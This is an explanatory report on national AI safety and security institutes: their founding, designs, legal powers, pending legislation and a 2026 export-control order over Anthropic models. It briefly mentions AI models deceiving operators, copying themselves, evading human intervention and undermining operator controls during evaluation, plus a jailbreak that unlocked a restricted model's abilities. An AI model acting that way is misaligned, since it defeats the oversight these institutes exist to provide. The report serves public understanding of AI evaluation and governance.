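# National Government AI Safety and Security Institutes

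## What the institutes are and how the first ones began

National AI safety and security institutes are government bodies that test advanced artificial intelligence, study its risks and report to ministers. Britain and the United States founded the first two within days of each other in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, India and Australia have since set up their own. The British body is the AI Security Institute (UK AISI), which was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025. The American institute is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the measurement agency of the US Department of Commerce, and has had three names. Neither can stop a company from releasing a product. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology presented to Parliament, said that the British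 institute was not a regulator, would not designate any system as "safe" and would not be responsible for release decisions.

### Models, tests and safeguards

The institutes mostly work on frontier models. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models of its time. The British government used a similar definition for its 2023 summit, according to *Informative preparatory papers on state of frontier AI and potential safety risks* (2023), a note on the summit papers by the law firm Norton Rose Fulbright. A model stops being a frontier model when better ones overtake it, so there can be no fixed list. The companies that train frontier models are called developers.

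An evaluation is a structured test of a model. Some evaluations test capability, for example by setting the model a series of hacking exercises and counting how many it completes. Others test the safeguards, which are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a model from giving harmful help. In these, the tester poses as a malicious user and tries to get that help. Testers need both results because a model may be able to do something dangerous but refuse to do it.

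The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology initially gave the British institute four areas to evaluate. The first was abilities that criminals and attackers could use, in fields including biology, chemistry and computer intrusion. The second was effects on society, such as bias and manipulation, and the third was the strength of safeguards. The fourth was loss of control, which covers a model's ability to deceive its operators, copy itself or evade human intervention. The department conceded that evaluations might fail to find the limits of a model's capabilities. Finding a danger is therefore more informative to a minister than finding none, because the test may have missed it.

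Pre-deployment testing is the evaluation of a model before its developer releases it. At that stage the developer can still strengthen the safeguards or delay the release. But only the developer has the model, so an outside tester needs either the developer's consent or a law that compels the developer to provide access.

An institute can test an open-weight model without asking the developer, because anyone can download its parameters, the numbers that training produces and that determine the model's behaviour. According to the US institute's own page, NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, it assessed one such model, GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released in June 2026. But such testing normally starts after the release, when nobody can recall the copies. Open-weight models also lag behind closed ones. The AI Security Institute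 found that on cyber tasks GLM-5.2 and another Chinese model, DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well as closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months. An institute that tested only open-weight models would therefore see new cyber capabilities about half a year after they appeared in closed models.

### What governments could not check in 2023

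Before the institutes existed, governments depended largely on developers to learn what new models could do. In November 2023, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote that most evaluations of the most advanced systems took place inside the leading companies, and that no one outside, including governments, could verify the results. The companies' safety research followed no common standard of quality.

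Some independent testing did take place. ARC Evals, a non-profit, had worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to assess before release whether their systems could replicate themselves and adapt, according to the first progress report of the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023). But the state had almost nobody who could judge such work. Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, wrote in the same report that when he arrived in June 2023 the department had roughly 1,500 civil servants, one of whom was a frontier AI researcher. That researcher had three years of experience in the field and had paused his doctorate to take the job.

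In its second report, the Frontier AI Taskforce (2023) called recruiting leading researchers its hardest challenge, because industry pay had risen sharply and companies also offered prestige and the chance to learn. Researchers in industry also had far more computing power than those in universities or the public sector.

Hogarth argued for a public tester because, without a neutral third party, the companies would be "marking their own homework". A non-profit might also meet that need. The department's second argument supports a government tester specifically, because some evaluations bear on national security and require very sensitive knowledge that only governments have access to. For example, testing whether a model's advice on a weapon would work may require facts that no government will give a private laboratory.

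### From taskforce to institute

The British institute began as the Foundation Model Taskforce, which had a rather different job. Rishi Sunak's government announced the taskforce in March 2023 and put an initial £100 million into it on 24 April. A foundation model is an AI system trained on huge volumes of data that can be used for many tasks. The term is broader than "frontier model" because it includes less capable systems. In the UK government's press release that day, *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce*, ministers promised "sovereign" national capabilities and broad adoption of the technology. They planned to spend the money on infrastructure and on procurement for public services, with the first pilots in those services within six months. Safety was in the plan largely as a way to make the public and business trust AI enough to use it, though Michelle Donelan, the technology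 secretary, said the taskforce would prioritise safety and reliability.

Ministers based the Foundation Model Taskforce on the one that had bought Britain's Covid vaccines, a small expert team with direct access to the prime minister. The emphasis had shifted towards safety by 18 June, when they appointed Ian Hogarth to lead it. The UK government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce* names safety research as a key focus for the coming months, ahead of a global summit on AI safety that Britain was to host in the autumn. It also reports that AI companies had committed to give the taskforce "early or priority access" to their models.

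On 7 September the government renamed it the Frontier AI Taskforce. Ministers explained in the UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023), a written statement of 19 September, that the new name acknowledged its role in evaluating risk at the frontier. According to the same statement, the taskforce also kept its older purpose, with teams strengthening British AI capability and delivering uses of frontier models in the public sector. Its advisory board, however, already looked like that of a security body, with the director of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and a deputy national security adviser serving alongside the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Paul Christiano.

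Hogarth measured progress by adding up his researchers' years of experience with frontier AI. The total rose from 3 years in June to 50 in early September and 150 by 30 October. This is an odd measure because a team could score well without testing any models, but it did reflect a real change in a department that had begun with one specialist. Progress on access was slower. The Frontier AI Taskforce wrote on 30 October that it had been working with the companies since June to secure the access they had promised.

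Sunak had already announced, on 26 October, that the taskforce's work would continue in an AI Safety Institute. *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* (Donelan, 2023), a letter to a House of Lords committee, described the institute as a more permanent structure. According to *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* (Markson, 2023), it took over the safety research and evaluations, while the department kept the work on finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening national AI capability. Those two purposes had led the April announcement, a little over six months earlier.

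### The Bletchley Park summit

The AI Safety Summit met at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023, with about 150 representatives of governments, companies, universities and civil society. On the first day, the countries present agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, a general statement of the opportunities and risks of frontier AI and the need to act on them together. Hogarth (2024) counted 28 signatories, including China, in a later progress report, *AI Safety Institute*.

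The second day's agreement, on testing, had fewer parties. The UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023) lists ten countries and the European Union, but not China. The companies were Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Hogarth presumably arrived at nine companies by counting Google and Google DeepMind as one.

These participants accepted that new models needed rigorous assessment before and after deployment. Governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in seeing that outside evaluations took place, each for the models developed in its own country and under its own law. They planned to invest in public testing capacity and, where they safely could, to share results with other countries where a model would be used. The companies agreed to support independent evaluation of the next versions of their models.

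The UK government described the agreement in firmer terms than the testing statement itself uses. Its *Chair’s Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023) reports an agreement to "state-led testing" of the next generation of models before release, and a government press release presented the deal as a move away from leaving judgements of safety solely to the companies. The testing statement sets no date or minimum level of access, and it attaches no consequence to a refusal or a bad result. In principle, it gave governments a role they had not had before, but whether any particular model reached a government tester still depended on its developer.

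Several attendees suggested that voluntary commitments would eventually need a legal basis. Another proposal was that governments should, in certain circumstances, presume a model dangerous until someone had proved it safe, which would have required models to pass checks before deployment. A third was that governments should test models early in training. The UK government left these ideas for later summits, so the first institutes opened with voluntary access.

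The United States announced its institute first, on the opening day. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo placed it at NIST as part of the response to an executive order on AI that President Biden had just signed. According to the US Department of Commerce (2023), the institute would help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, develop standards for authenticating AI-generated content, and provide testing environments for researchers. A day later, NIST (2023) invited outside organisations to join a consortium on evaluation methods, which it described as a core element of the institute.

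Britain launched its institute on 2 November as the "world's first". By that day there was already an American institute for it to sign a partnership with, so the claim rests on Sunak's announcement the week before and the team he already had. In the UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, ministers set the institute's first task as having tests ready before the release of the powerful models expected in 2024, including open-source ones. Singapore agreed to collaborate on testing. The German government was more reserved, saying it was "interestedly taking notice" and looked forward to exploring possible cooperation.

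The two institutes differed from the start. The British one inherited a research team set up to run tests, while the American one grew out of an agency that writes standards and measurement methods for others to use. Hogarth reported that by February 2024 the British institute had 23 technical researchers and had begun pre-deployment testing.

### Seoul and the spread of the model

South Korea hosted the next summit, in May 2024. By then the British institute had more than 30 technical researchers, according to the AI Safety Institute (2024). Raimondo used the summit to publish a strategy for the American institute and propose a global network. The US Department of Commerce, which announced the proposal, described a network of AI safety institutes "and other government-backed scientific offices", so a government could take part without copying the British or American design. The network first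 met in San Francisco that November.

Institutes had begun to spread before the Seoul summit. Japan opened its institute in February 2024, and Singapore gave the role to an existing university centre in the month of the summit. South Korea and Canada followed in November 2024, France and India in early 2025, and Australia announced its own late that year. The summit gave the institutes a forum, and the chance to send a body of their own to it probably had some influence on governments that were still deciding.

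The table's British and American rows are based on official pages from autumn 2026. The other rows give each institute's name and host at launch, and some of these may have changed since.

| Country | Institute | Earlier names | Founded | Host body | Main job |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | AI Security Institute | AI Safety Institute | 2023 | Cabinet Office | Tests advanced models, researches risks and remedies, informs government |
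| United States | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | US AI Safety Institute; Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) | 2023 | NIST, Department of Commerce | Tests models for national-security risks under voluntary agreements, assesses foreign models, helps with standards |
| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | None | 2024 | Information-technology Promotion Agency | Guidance and methods for safety evaluation |
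| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Digital Trust Centre | 2024 | Nanyang Technological University | Research on testing and safe deployment |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | None | 2024 | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | Evaluation, research and policy support |
| Canada | Canadian AI Safety Institute | None | 2024 | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | Funds and directs safety research |
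| France | National Institute for the Evaluation and Security of AI (INESIA) | None | 2025 | General Secretariat for Defence and National Security | Coordinates evaluation work in existing public bodies |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | None | 2025 | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology | Coordinates research at universities and other partners |
| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | None | 2025 (announced) | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Monitors and tests advanced AI, advises government |

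The British institute recently left the science department under changes set out in the Cabinet Office's July 2026 fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The government's page for the AI Security Institute now places it in the Cabinet Office, although the institute's own website still named the old department in October. The same reorganisation created an "AI Taskforce" at the centre of government, a new body for AI strategy that shares only its name with the taskforce of 2023.

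The European Union's AI Office evaluates models and takes part in the international network, but it is not in the table because it belongs to the European Commission rather than to any one state, and because it is a regulator. It enforces the EU's AI Act against developers of general-purpose models, who must by law give it information.

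## Evaluator, regulator, research laboratory or standards body

Governments can choose from four basic designs. An evaluator tests particular models and reports its findings. A regulator decides whether a developer may go ahead. A research laboratory studies how models behave and why, and a standards body sets out how others should build or test models. Unlike the AI Office, the national institutes do not enforce rules, and some focus more on research or guidance than on testing.

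| Design | What goes in | What the body does | What comes out | How it typically fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Access to a model, usually by agreement | Tests capabilities and safeguards | A report to the developer and ministers | The developer withholds access, or nobody acts on the report |
| Regulator | Information that the law obliges developers to supply, and power to refuse or punish | Compares the evidence with a legal requirement | A permission, refusal or penalty | Rules fall behind the technology, or the industry gains influence over them |
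| Research laboratory | Scientists, computing power and models to experiment on | Studies how abilities and faults arise and which remedies work | A scientific result, method or tool | Results come too late for any decision |
| Standards body | Expertise from companies, researchers and agencies | Drafts, consults and revises | A standard or guideline, usually voluntary | Companies ignore it, or it asks only for what they already do |

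Most institutes combine these roles. The British institute is an evaluator with a research laboratory attached, and the American one is an evaluator that also does standards work. The South Korean, French and Australian institutes are closer to evaluators, and the Canadian and Indian ones are closer to research laboratories. Japan's is closest to a standards body. Singapore's does both research and assurance, which means checking AI products for buyers and users.

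An evaluator also has a practical reason to do research. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the National Security Agency (NSA), Tabassi, a former chief AI adviser at NIST, and Duffy argue that there is no settled science of testing frontier models. Benchmarks, the standard sets of test tasks, no longer distinguish between models once the best ones solve nearly every task, and published results often omit how uncertain they are. If this is right, an evaluator must study its own tests to know how well they work. But the two jobs conflict over publication. Scientists want to publish, while the US institute's agreements with developers, as NIST (2026) describes them, provide for confidential sharing of results.

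### One finding under each design

In a hypothetical case, a developer plans to release a model in three weeks. In a test, the model takes over a simulated company network without human help in 3 of 10 attempts, and a tester bypasses its safeguards within six hours.

An evaluator has access to a model because the developer agreed to provide it. No court will review the evaluator's report, so it can send its findings to the developer and warn ministers quickly, perhaps within days. The developer may strengthen the safeguards or postpone the release, but it may also dispute the findings and release the model on schedule. Ministers can then press the company, tell banks and hospitals to prepare, or look for a power to act under some other law.

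A regulator can keep the model off the market, but it first has to decide whether 3 successes in 10 attempts counts as failing, which requires a standard set in advance. The developer's lawyers will point out that ten attempts prove little, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the true success rate runs from about 7 to 65 per cent if the attempts are independent. So the regulator orders more runs or makes stronger safeguards a condition of release. If its power covers only release, the developer can keep using the model internally in the meantime.

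A research laboratory would try to find out why three attempts succeeded and seven failed. Its scientists might vary the model's tools and computing time, compare earlier versions, and test a monitor that detects the attack. Their results could improve the safeguards of many later models, but this model would probably be on sale before they finished. They might also have to leave the most useful details out of their paper because attackers could use them.

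Staff at a standards body could use this case to work out how many attempts a cyber test needs, which tools the model should have and how testers should report the result. They would have no decision to make about the model itself. Drafting a standard, collecting comments and revising it would take many months, but testers in different countries could then compare their findings.

American officials acted on real cyber fears twice in the summer of 2026, without having settled on any of these designs. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and that the company then spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release without established rules. OpenAI, hoping to avoid the same treatment, limited GPT-5.6 at launch to partners the government had vetted, then released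 it publicly after negotiations and testing with the Commerce Department. Both companies objected that the government's actions were out of proportion to the problems officials had identified, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). The government was in effect acting as a regulator without a set procedure, so neither company could know beforehand what would satisfy it.

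### What carries over from older agencies

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road safety agency, is an evaluator, standards body and regulator in one. It crashes cars carrying dummies into walls, shares the data with the public and prescribes national safety standards, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026). Manufacturers certify their own cars, but the agency can buy cars from dealers, test them without anyone's consent and order a recall. An AI safety institute can also test open-weight models without consent, but it needs the developer to give it access to a closed model before release.

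The crash test is also a poor model for testing AI. Car makers design for it, but a car that protects a dummy at 35 miles an hour will also protect a passenger, at least in that sort of crash. A language model that has seen the test tasks during training may have learned only the answers. Unlike NHTSA, the American institute has stopped publishing its reports on how safely certain AI systems performed, and in August 2026 Congress began asking why, ABC News reported.

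The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) puts the burden of proof on the drug's maker, which must show the agency that a new drug is safe and effective before anyone may sell it in the United States. The maker runs and pays for the trials, and the FDA examines the plan before the first human volunteer takes the drug. The agency therefore sees far more than a tester who gets a finished product for a few weeks. AI law could borrow both the burden of proof and the early review. Early review would be useful because a model can do damage while its developer is still testing it or using it internally.

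The drug trial is harder to apply to AI. A drug is a fixed substance for a stated illness, whereas a general-purpose model has no single use, and its abilities can grow when someone connects it to new tools. Nguyen and colleagues therefore prefer certifying a developer's processes and continuous monitoring to certifying one version of a model on one day. Politics has been another obstacle, since the Trump administration publicly resisted anything like "an FDA for AI", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).

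Accident investigators start work after something has gone wrong. After a plane crash, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) can subpoena records and witnesses, and it invites the manufacturer's engineers to take part because they know the machine best. It then publishes a probable cause and recommendations, which it cannot enforce. Federal law keeps its reports out of lawsuits for damages, which makes it less risky for a company to help find the cause. An investigator with these powers and limits would be useful for AI incidents. But a plane crash is public and leaves a flight recorder, while the only traces of an AI failure may be on the developer's own servers. Having to wait for an accident is also a serious defect if the first one could be catastrophic.

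NIST's face recognition tests show that a body can evaluate products and publish the results without compelling companies to take part. Companies submit their software voluntarily because buyers read the rankings. NIST runs the software on images the companies have never seen and publishes the results under their names. Hidden test data also suit AI well. In July 2026 NIST launched a programme that tests models on data kept from their makers, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*. The commercial incentive to take part is weaker when tests measure danger. A good score for safeguards might attract customers, but a developer has little reason to want a public table showing how much its model helps hackers.

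Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is part of GCHQ and can draw on secret intelligence, yet much of its work is public advice and help for organisations that have suffered attacks. It leaves fines to the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law. In a 2023 memorandum, the two bodies agreed that the NCSC would seek an organisation's consent before passing on anything the organisation had told it in confidence. An AI institute needs the same combination of secret knowledge and a confidential channel to companies. But it may be less welcome, because a developer with a launch date may see a government test mainly as a delay, whereas the victim of an attack calls the NCSC for help.

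### Keeping testing apart from regulation

The 2023 memorandum reflects the common argument that testers should be separate from regulators because people speak more freely to someone who cannot punish them. This argument has some force for AI, since a tester depends on the developer to explain which versions of a model exist, what tools it was built to use and what went wrong in internal tests. Engineers will probably let lawyers write the answers if they expect them to be used for enforcement.

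Yet the NTSB has subpoena power and still gets cooperation. Limits on how others may use its findings reassure companies, as does its inability to fine them. A government could likewise require developers to provide access while denying the tester any power to punish them. The argument from candour therefore supports a separate tester but is a poor argument for voluntary access. Nguyen and colleagues point out that companies now grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time. A developer that is frank with the tester this year can stop cooperating after an unwelcome report.

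The other argument for separating evaluators from regulators is recruitment. Many researchers would presumably rather run experiments than draft enforcement notices, and companies can offer them more money than either kind of public body. The quick growth of Hogarth's team is only weak evidence for this view, because Britain had no AI regulator competing for the same people. Regulators can also recruit scientists, as the FDA has long done in large numbers for its decisions on whether to approve products.

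Those who want to join the two functions worry that advice nobody has to follow may be acted on too late, as happened on American railways. After a fatal crash at Darien, Connecticut, in 1969, the NTSB pressed for automatic systems to stop trains from colliding. Congress did not require them until 2008, after another collision had killed 25 people in California, and the railways finished installing them in 2020. A recommendation about an AI model would become worthless much sooner, because the model may be replaced within months.

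A combined body may be slow to find fault with a product it has approved. Congress made the NTSB fully independent of the Department of Transportation in 1974 so that it could criticise the regulators there. Immature tests are also a weaker basis for refusing approval than for issuing a warning. The better arrangement is probably a separate tester with a legal right to information, and a regulator that must respond to its findings by a deadline. American law already requires the transport secretary to respond to the NTSB's recommendations within 90 days. The secretary may reject them but must give reasons.

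### Hassabis's proposal for a "FINRA for AI"

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a body that would start as an evaluator and could later become a regulator. His essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, models it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American brokerage firms. FINRA is private and the industry pays for it, but it works under the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the government's financial markets regulator.

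Under the plan, the new body would choose benchmarks and classify any model that scored above certain thresholds as "Frontier-class". Developers would voluntarily share these models for review up to 30 days before release. Testers, working with federal agencies and national laboratories, would examine cyber and biological capabilities and look for deception or attempts to evade safeguards. The body would at first design its tests in consultation with developers, and later write its own and keep them secret so that nobody could train a model to pass. Once the procedure had been shown to work, any such model, open or closed, would have to pass before going on sale in the United States, regardless of where it was developed. Hassabis also suggested that the body could coordinate a slowdown among the leading developers if the danger were serious enough. He told Axios that he wanted the body to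 be operating before the end of the year, with a majority of independent members on its board.

In its voluntary stage, this body would do much the same work as the US institute. NDTV noted at the time that building technical standards and evaluating AI systems were already among the institute's core responsibilities. Hassabis would add industry money for staff and computing, and a route to compulsory testing, which would need legislation or a suitable existing power. FINRA's rules bind brokers because those who deal with the public generally have to belong to it, and because the SEC backs it under authority from Congress. Copying FINRA's board and funding would not give a new body compulsory membership or that legal backing.

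Industry funding is also the plan's main weakness. Nguyen and colleagues compare it with the funding of credit-rating agencies, which were paid by the issuers whose bonds they rated and lost public trust in the 2008 crisis. FINRA's answer is to have more public governors than industry ones, but public governors can develop conflicts of interest too. Nguyen and colleagues would therefore separate funding by function. Only neutral funders would pay for specifying what "safe" and "tested" mean, developers would pay for shared testing infrastructure, and institutions with a public-interest record would carry out the evaluations. Developers would also have to commit both money and access for several years, including access to models they use only internally, so that they could not quietly withdraw either.

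Axios reported a related fear that a complicated certification process would favor companies that already have the lawyers and security teams to handle it. Hassabis would exempt models below the frontier, which would protect most start-ups but not one that reaches the frontier. Steele (2026), in *Financial Crises Teach Us That AI Self-Regulation Must Not Replace a Broader Regulatory Framework*, accepts self-regulatory bodies only as one part of AI regulation.

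Hassabis's rivals praised his plan but preferred other approaches. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wanted a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration, with the power from the start to block releases. Sam Altman of OpenAI proposed an American-led international forum, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that would certify countries and companies. Within a week of Hassabis's essay, Claims Journal published a report that the White House was reviewing a similar plan for an AI regulator under the SEC, and that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop it. How the government would fund the regulator and what it would test remained unclear.

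The agreement that President Trump reached with several technology companies on 29 September was much looser. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) lists its four layers: internal controls, internal teams that verify them, third-party auditors, and a committee of each company's board. The agreement has no formal enforcement mechanism, and none of its layers is an examiner shared by the companies, as Hassabis had in mind.

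### The US institute as a standards body

The US institute already writes some of the specifications that Nguyen and colleagues want neutral funding to pay for, mainly in a numbered series called NIST AI 800. The earliest, AI 800-1, sets out voluntary practices for managing the misuse of powerful general-purpose models. The institute took public comments on a second draft until 15 March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. Digital Policy Alert's *United States of America* lists the close of comments as the last event in its timeline, which illustrates how slowly an institute designed as a standards body can move.

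Later documents in the series deal with measurement. AI 800-2, which was open for comment until the end of March 2026, gives evaluators methods for making automated tests valid, transparent and reproducible. AI 800-3 argues, in NIST's summary, that evaluators should explicitly adopt a statistical model when they analyse results. If an AI model solves 30 of 40 hacking tasks, its score on those tasks is exactly 75 per cent. If the 40 are a random sample of all such tasks, its score on the whole class is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. If someone picked them for convenience, the size of that uncertainty is unknown. Two testers who both report 75 per cent can therefore mean different things. AI 800-4 draws on workshops and published research to collect the practices and difficulties of monitoring models already in use.

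The institute's most openly promotional standards project is the AI Agent Standards Initiative, launched on 17 February 2026. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, such as managing email or writing and correcting code. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* sets out three strands of work: industry-led standards, open protocols that let agents work with other systems, and research on agents' security and identity. Identity matters when, for example, a bank's computer has to tell whose agent is requesting a payment and whether the owner has authorised it. The stated aims include confident adoption of agents and American technological dominance, and NIST promises only voluntary guidelines in its *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026). The institute received about 400 responses to its request for views on agent security.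 Companies may agree on protocols fairly easily because they profit when their products work together, but they gain less from a standard that slows a product down.

The institute gave safety a larger place in the ten practices, also voluntary, that it issued with two security agencies in autumn 2026. These cover agents that act without instruction and undermine an operator's controls during training or evaluation. According to ExecutiveGov, the practices say developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that it is contained before agents resume work, and notify the government.

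Purchasing can give such documents some force without a regulator. By March 2026 the institute had an agreement with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the federal government. FedScoop's *GSA, NIST team up to evaluate AI before agency deployments* reports that the institute would help the GSA evaluate models, choose and interpret benchmarks, and run tests in real federal work. The tests support USAi, a platform where agencies try out different models. The partners also planned checklists for other agencies to adopt.

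The GSA had separately drafted a contract clause giving the government a right to evaluate AI systems it buys, for safety and truthfulness but also for "unsolicited ideological content". Suppliers would have to accept these tests to win the contract, though developers could still sell the same model to everyone else. The GSA did not answer FedScoop's questions about its criteria or whether it would publish the assessments.

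## Legal basis and powers

A condition in a government contract binds only the companies that want the contract. No national institute has legal power over other companies, although some sit under a minister who does. By contrast, the AI Act allows the EU AI Office to demand access to a model, restrict its sale and fine its developer.

| Body | What created it | Can it compel access or information? | Can it delay or stop a release? | Can it impose a fine? | Who can abolish it? |
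|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | A ministerial decision in 2023 | No | No | No | Ministers |
| US institute (CAISSI) | A decision of the commerce secretary in 2023, under NIST's general powers | No | No, but the commerce secretary has used export controls against a model | No | The commerce secretary |
| Korea AI Safety Institute | A government decision in 2024; the AI Basic Act has covered it since January 2026 | No, but the science minister can demand documents | No, but the minister can order a company to stop breaking the act | No, but the minister can, up to 30 million won | The science minister |
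| Japan AI Safety Institute | A government decision in 2024 | No | No | No | The government |
| EU AI Office | A European Commission decision in 2024; its powers come from the AI Act | Yes | It cannot require approval before release, but it can have a model restricted, withdrawn or recalled | Yes, up to 3 per cent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | The Commission can reorganise the office, but only the EU's legislators can repeal the powers |

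The institutes in Singapore, Canada, France, India and Australia also began with government decisions, and none of them can compel a developer to do anything.

### Britain's missing bill

UK AISI is a team of civil servants within a government department and has no legal existence of its own. Ministers created it without legislation, and the government moved it to the Cabinet Office in July 2026 in the same way. A future government could also close it without legislation.

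In its 2024 manifesto, Labour promised binding rules for the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models. The King's Speech that July, which set out the new government's programme, repeated the aim but listed no AI bill. In November 2024 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, said he expected to legislate in 2025. He said the legislation would make the voluntary testing agreements binding and turn the institute into an arm's-length body, which ministers fund but do not run from day to day. Ministers postponed the bill, reportedly to align with the Trump administration, and then planned a wider one that would also cover copyright. They had not introduced it by September 2026.

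Opinion in Parliament is divided. In a House of Lords debate on 4 June, a member of the last Conservative government opposed a single AI regulator, wanted existing regulators to apply common principles, and named the institute as something Britain was doing well (Parallel Parliament, 2026). At least 13 British regulators have some responsibility for AI, and none specialises in it, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told* (2026).

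On 14 September 2026, after an inquiry of more than a year, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights instead called for a comprehensive AI bill and a single regulator. Regulators had warned the committee in February that new statutory powers would not be enough without more money and closer cooperation.

A single regulator would not necessarily change the institute's position, because Parliament could create one to deal with discrimination or privacy and leave the testing of frontier models as it is. *UK needs regulation to tackle superintelligent AI, researchers, lawmakers say* (Figueiredo, 2026) reported that speakers at an event in Parliament a week before the committee's call had asked more specifically for licences for advanced AI and a statutory footing for the institute. A private member's bill (one not introduced by the government) from the Conservative peer Lord Holmes proposes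 a statutory AI Authority that would coordinate regulators, look for gaps between them and monitor systemic risks (Holmes, 2026, *Parliamentary One Pager AI Bill*). Such bills seldom become law without the government's help.

### American bills to codify the institute

The US institute also has no statute of its own. It relies on NIST's general powers to do research, develop measurement methods and write voluntary standards, which Congress extended to AI in 2020. Those powers did not depend on President Biden's executive order on AI, so they survived when President Trump revoked it in January 2025. But a commerce secretary would not need a law repealed to close the institute. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Congress appropriated up to $10 million for it in fiscal 2026, wording that sets no minimum.

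In 2026, members of Congress proposed at least four times to write the institute into law. Two other bills would create powers over frontier models but give them to someone other than the institute.

| Bill | Sponsors | Main content | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Future of AI Innovation Act (S. 3952) | Sens. Young and Cantwell | Establishes the institute at NIST as CAISI, with test facilities and voluntary standards | Reintroduced in the Senate in 2026 |
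| American Leadership in AI Act | Reps. Lieu and Obernolte | Establishes CAISI at NIST as one of more than 20 AI proposals | In committee since 27 April 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | Reps. Trahan and Obernolte | Codifies CAISI with $100 million a year for 2027–2029 and overrides many state AI laws for three years | Published as a draft on 4 June 2026 |
| AI Security and Innovation Act (H.R. 9363) | Rep. Obernolte and others | Establishes a Center for AI Security and Innovation at NIST with $20 million a year | Approved 29–0 in committee on 25 June 2026 |
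| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Reps. Obernolte and Trahan | Allows the commerce secretary to suspend a model in an emergency | In committee since 23 July 2026; Trahan is rewriting it |
| American AI Security Act | Reps. Gottheimer and Lawler | Requires a review by the NSA before release | In committee since 10 November 2026 |

The Senate bill would keep most of the institute's work voluntary, according to the summary in Congress.wiki's *Future of Artificial Intelligence Innovation Act of 2026* (2026). The draft Great American AI Act would also do this. Nextgov's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026) reports that under the draft, CAISI would write voluntary guidance, study national security risks and monitor foreign competitors, and the commerce secretary would choose its director.

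Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sponsored four of the six bills, and H.R. 9363 has advanced furthest of the four. The House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026) would require the commerce secretary to set up the centre within 60 days. The centre would evaluate American and foreign models, sign voluntary agreements with developers and could send its assessments directly to the National Security Council. The director would decide what to publish but would have no regulatory, rule-making or enforcement authority. Before approving the bill, the committee added to the centre's duties work on standards for agents, on explaining how models reach their outputs, and on how far AI systems can carry out AI research themselves.

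The bill also has a confidentiality clause that would bar the centre from publishing information from a developer without the developer's consent. No federal, state or local government could use that information to regulate the activity concerned. A regulator that learned of a dangerous fault only from such information would presumably have to prove the fault from other evidence. The clause applies to information "shared with or provided to" the director by the company, so it is less clear whether it would cover the centre's own test results.

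The centre would be more secure than the present institute, but its section of the law would expire after five years. The director would have no fixed term, so a secretary could still remove one as abruptly as in April 2026, when the institute's new director lost the job within days of starting, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). The $20 million a year is an authorisation, which permits spending but does not provide the money. Roll Call reported that Obernolte called the sum insufficient and moved to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre would need.

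### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

While Congress was considering these bills, the Commerce Department took two Anthropic models off the market under a law written for other purposes. Mythos 5 is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws, and Fable 5 is a version with extra safeguards for public use. Amazon had told the government about a jailbreak, a way around the safeguards, that gave Fable 5 the abilities of Mythos 5. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026) reports that Anthropic called the jailbreaks "simple" and said other public models had similar weaknesses.

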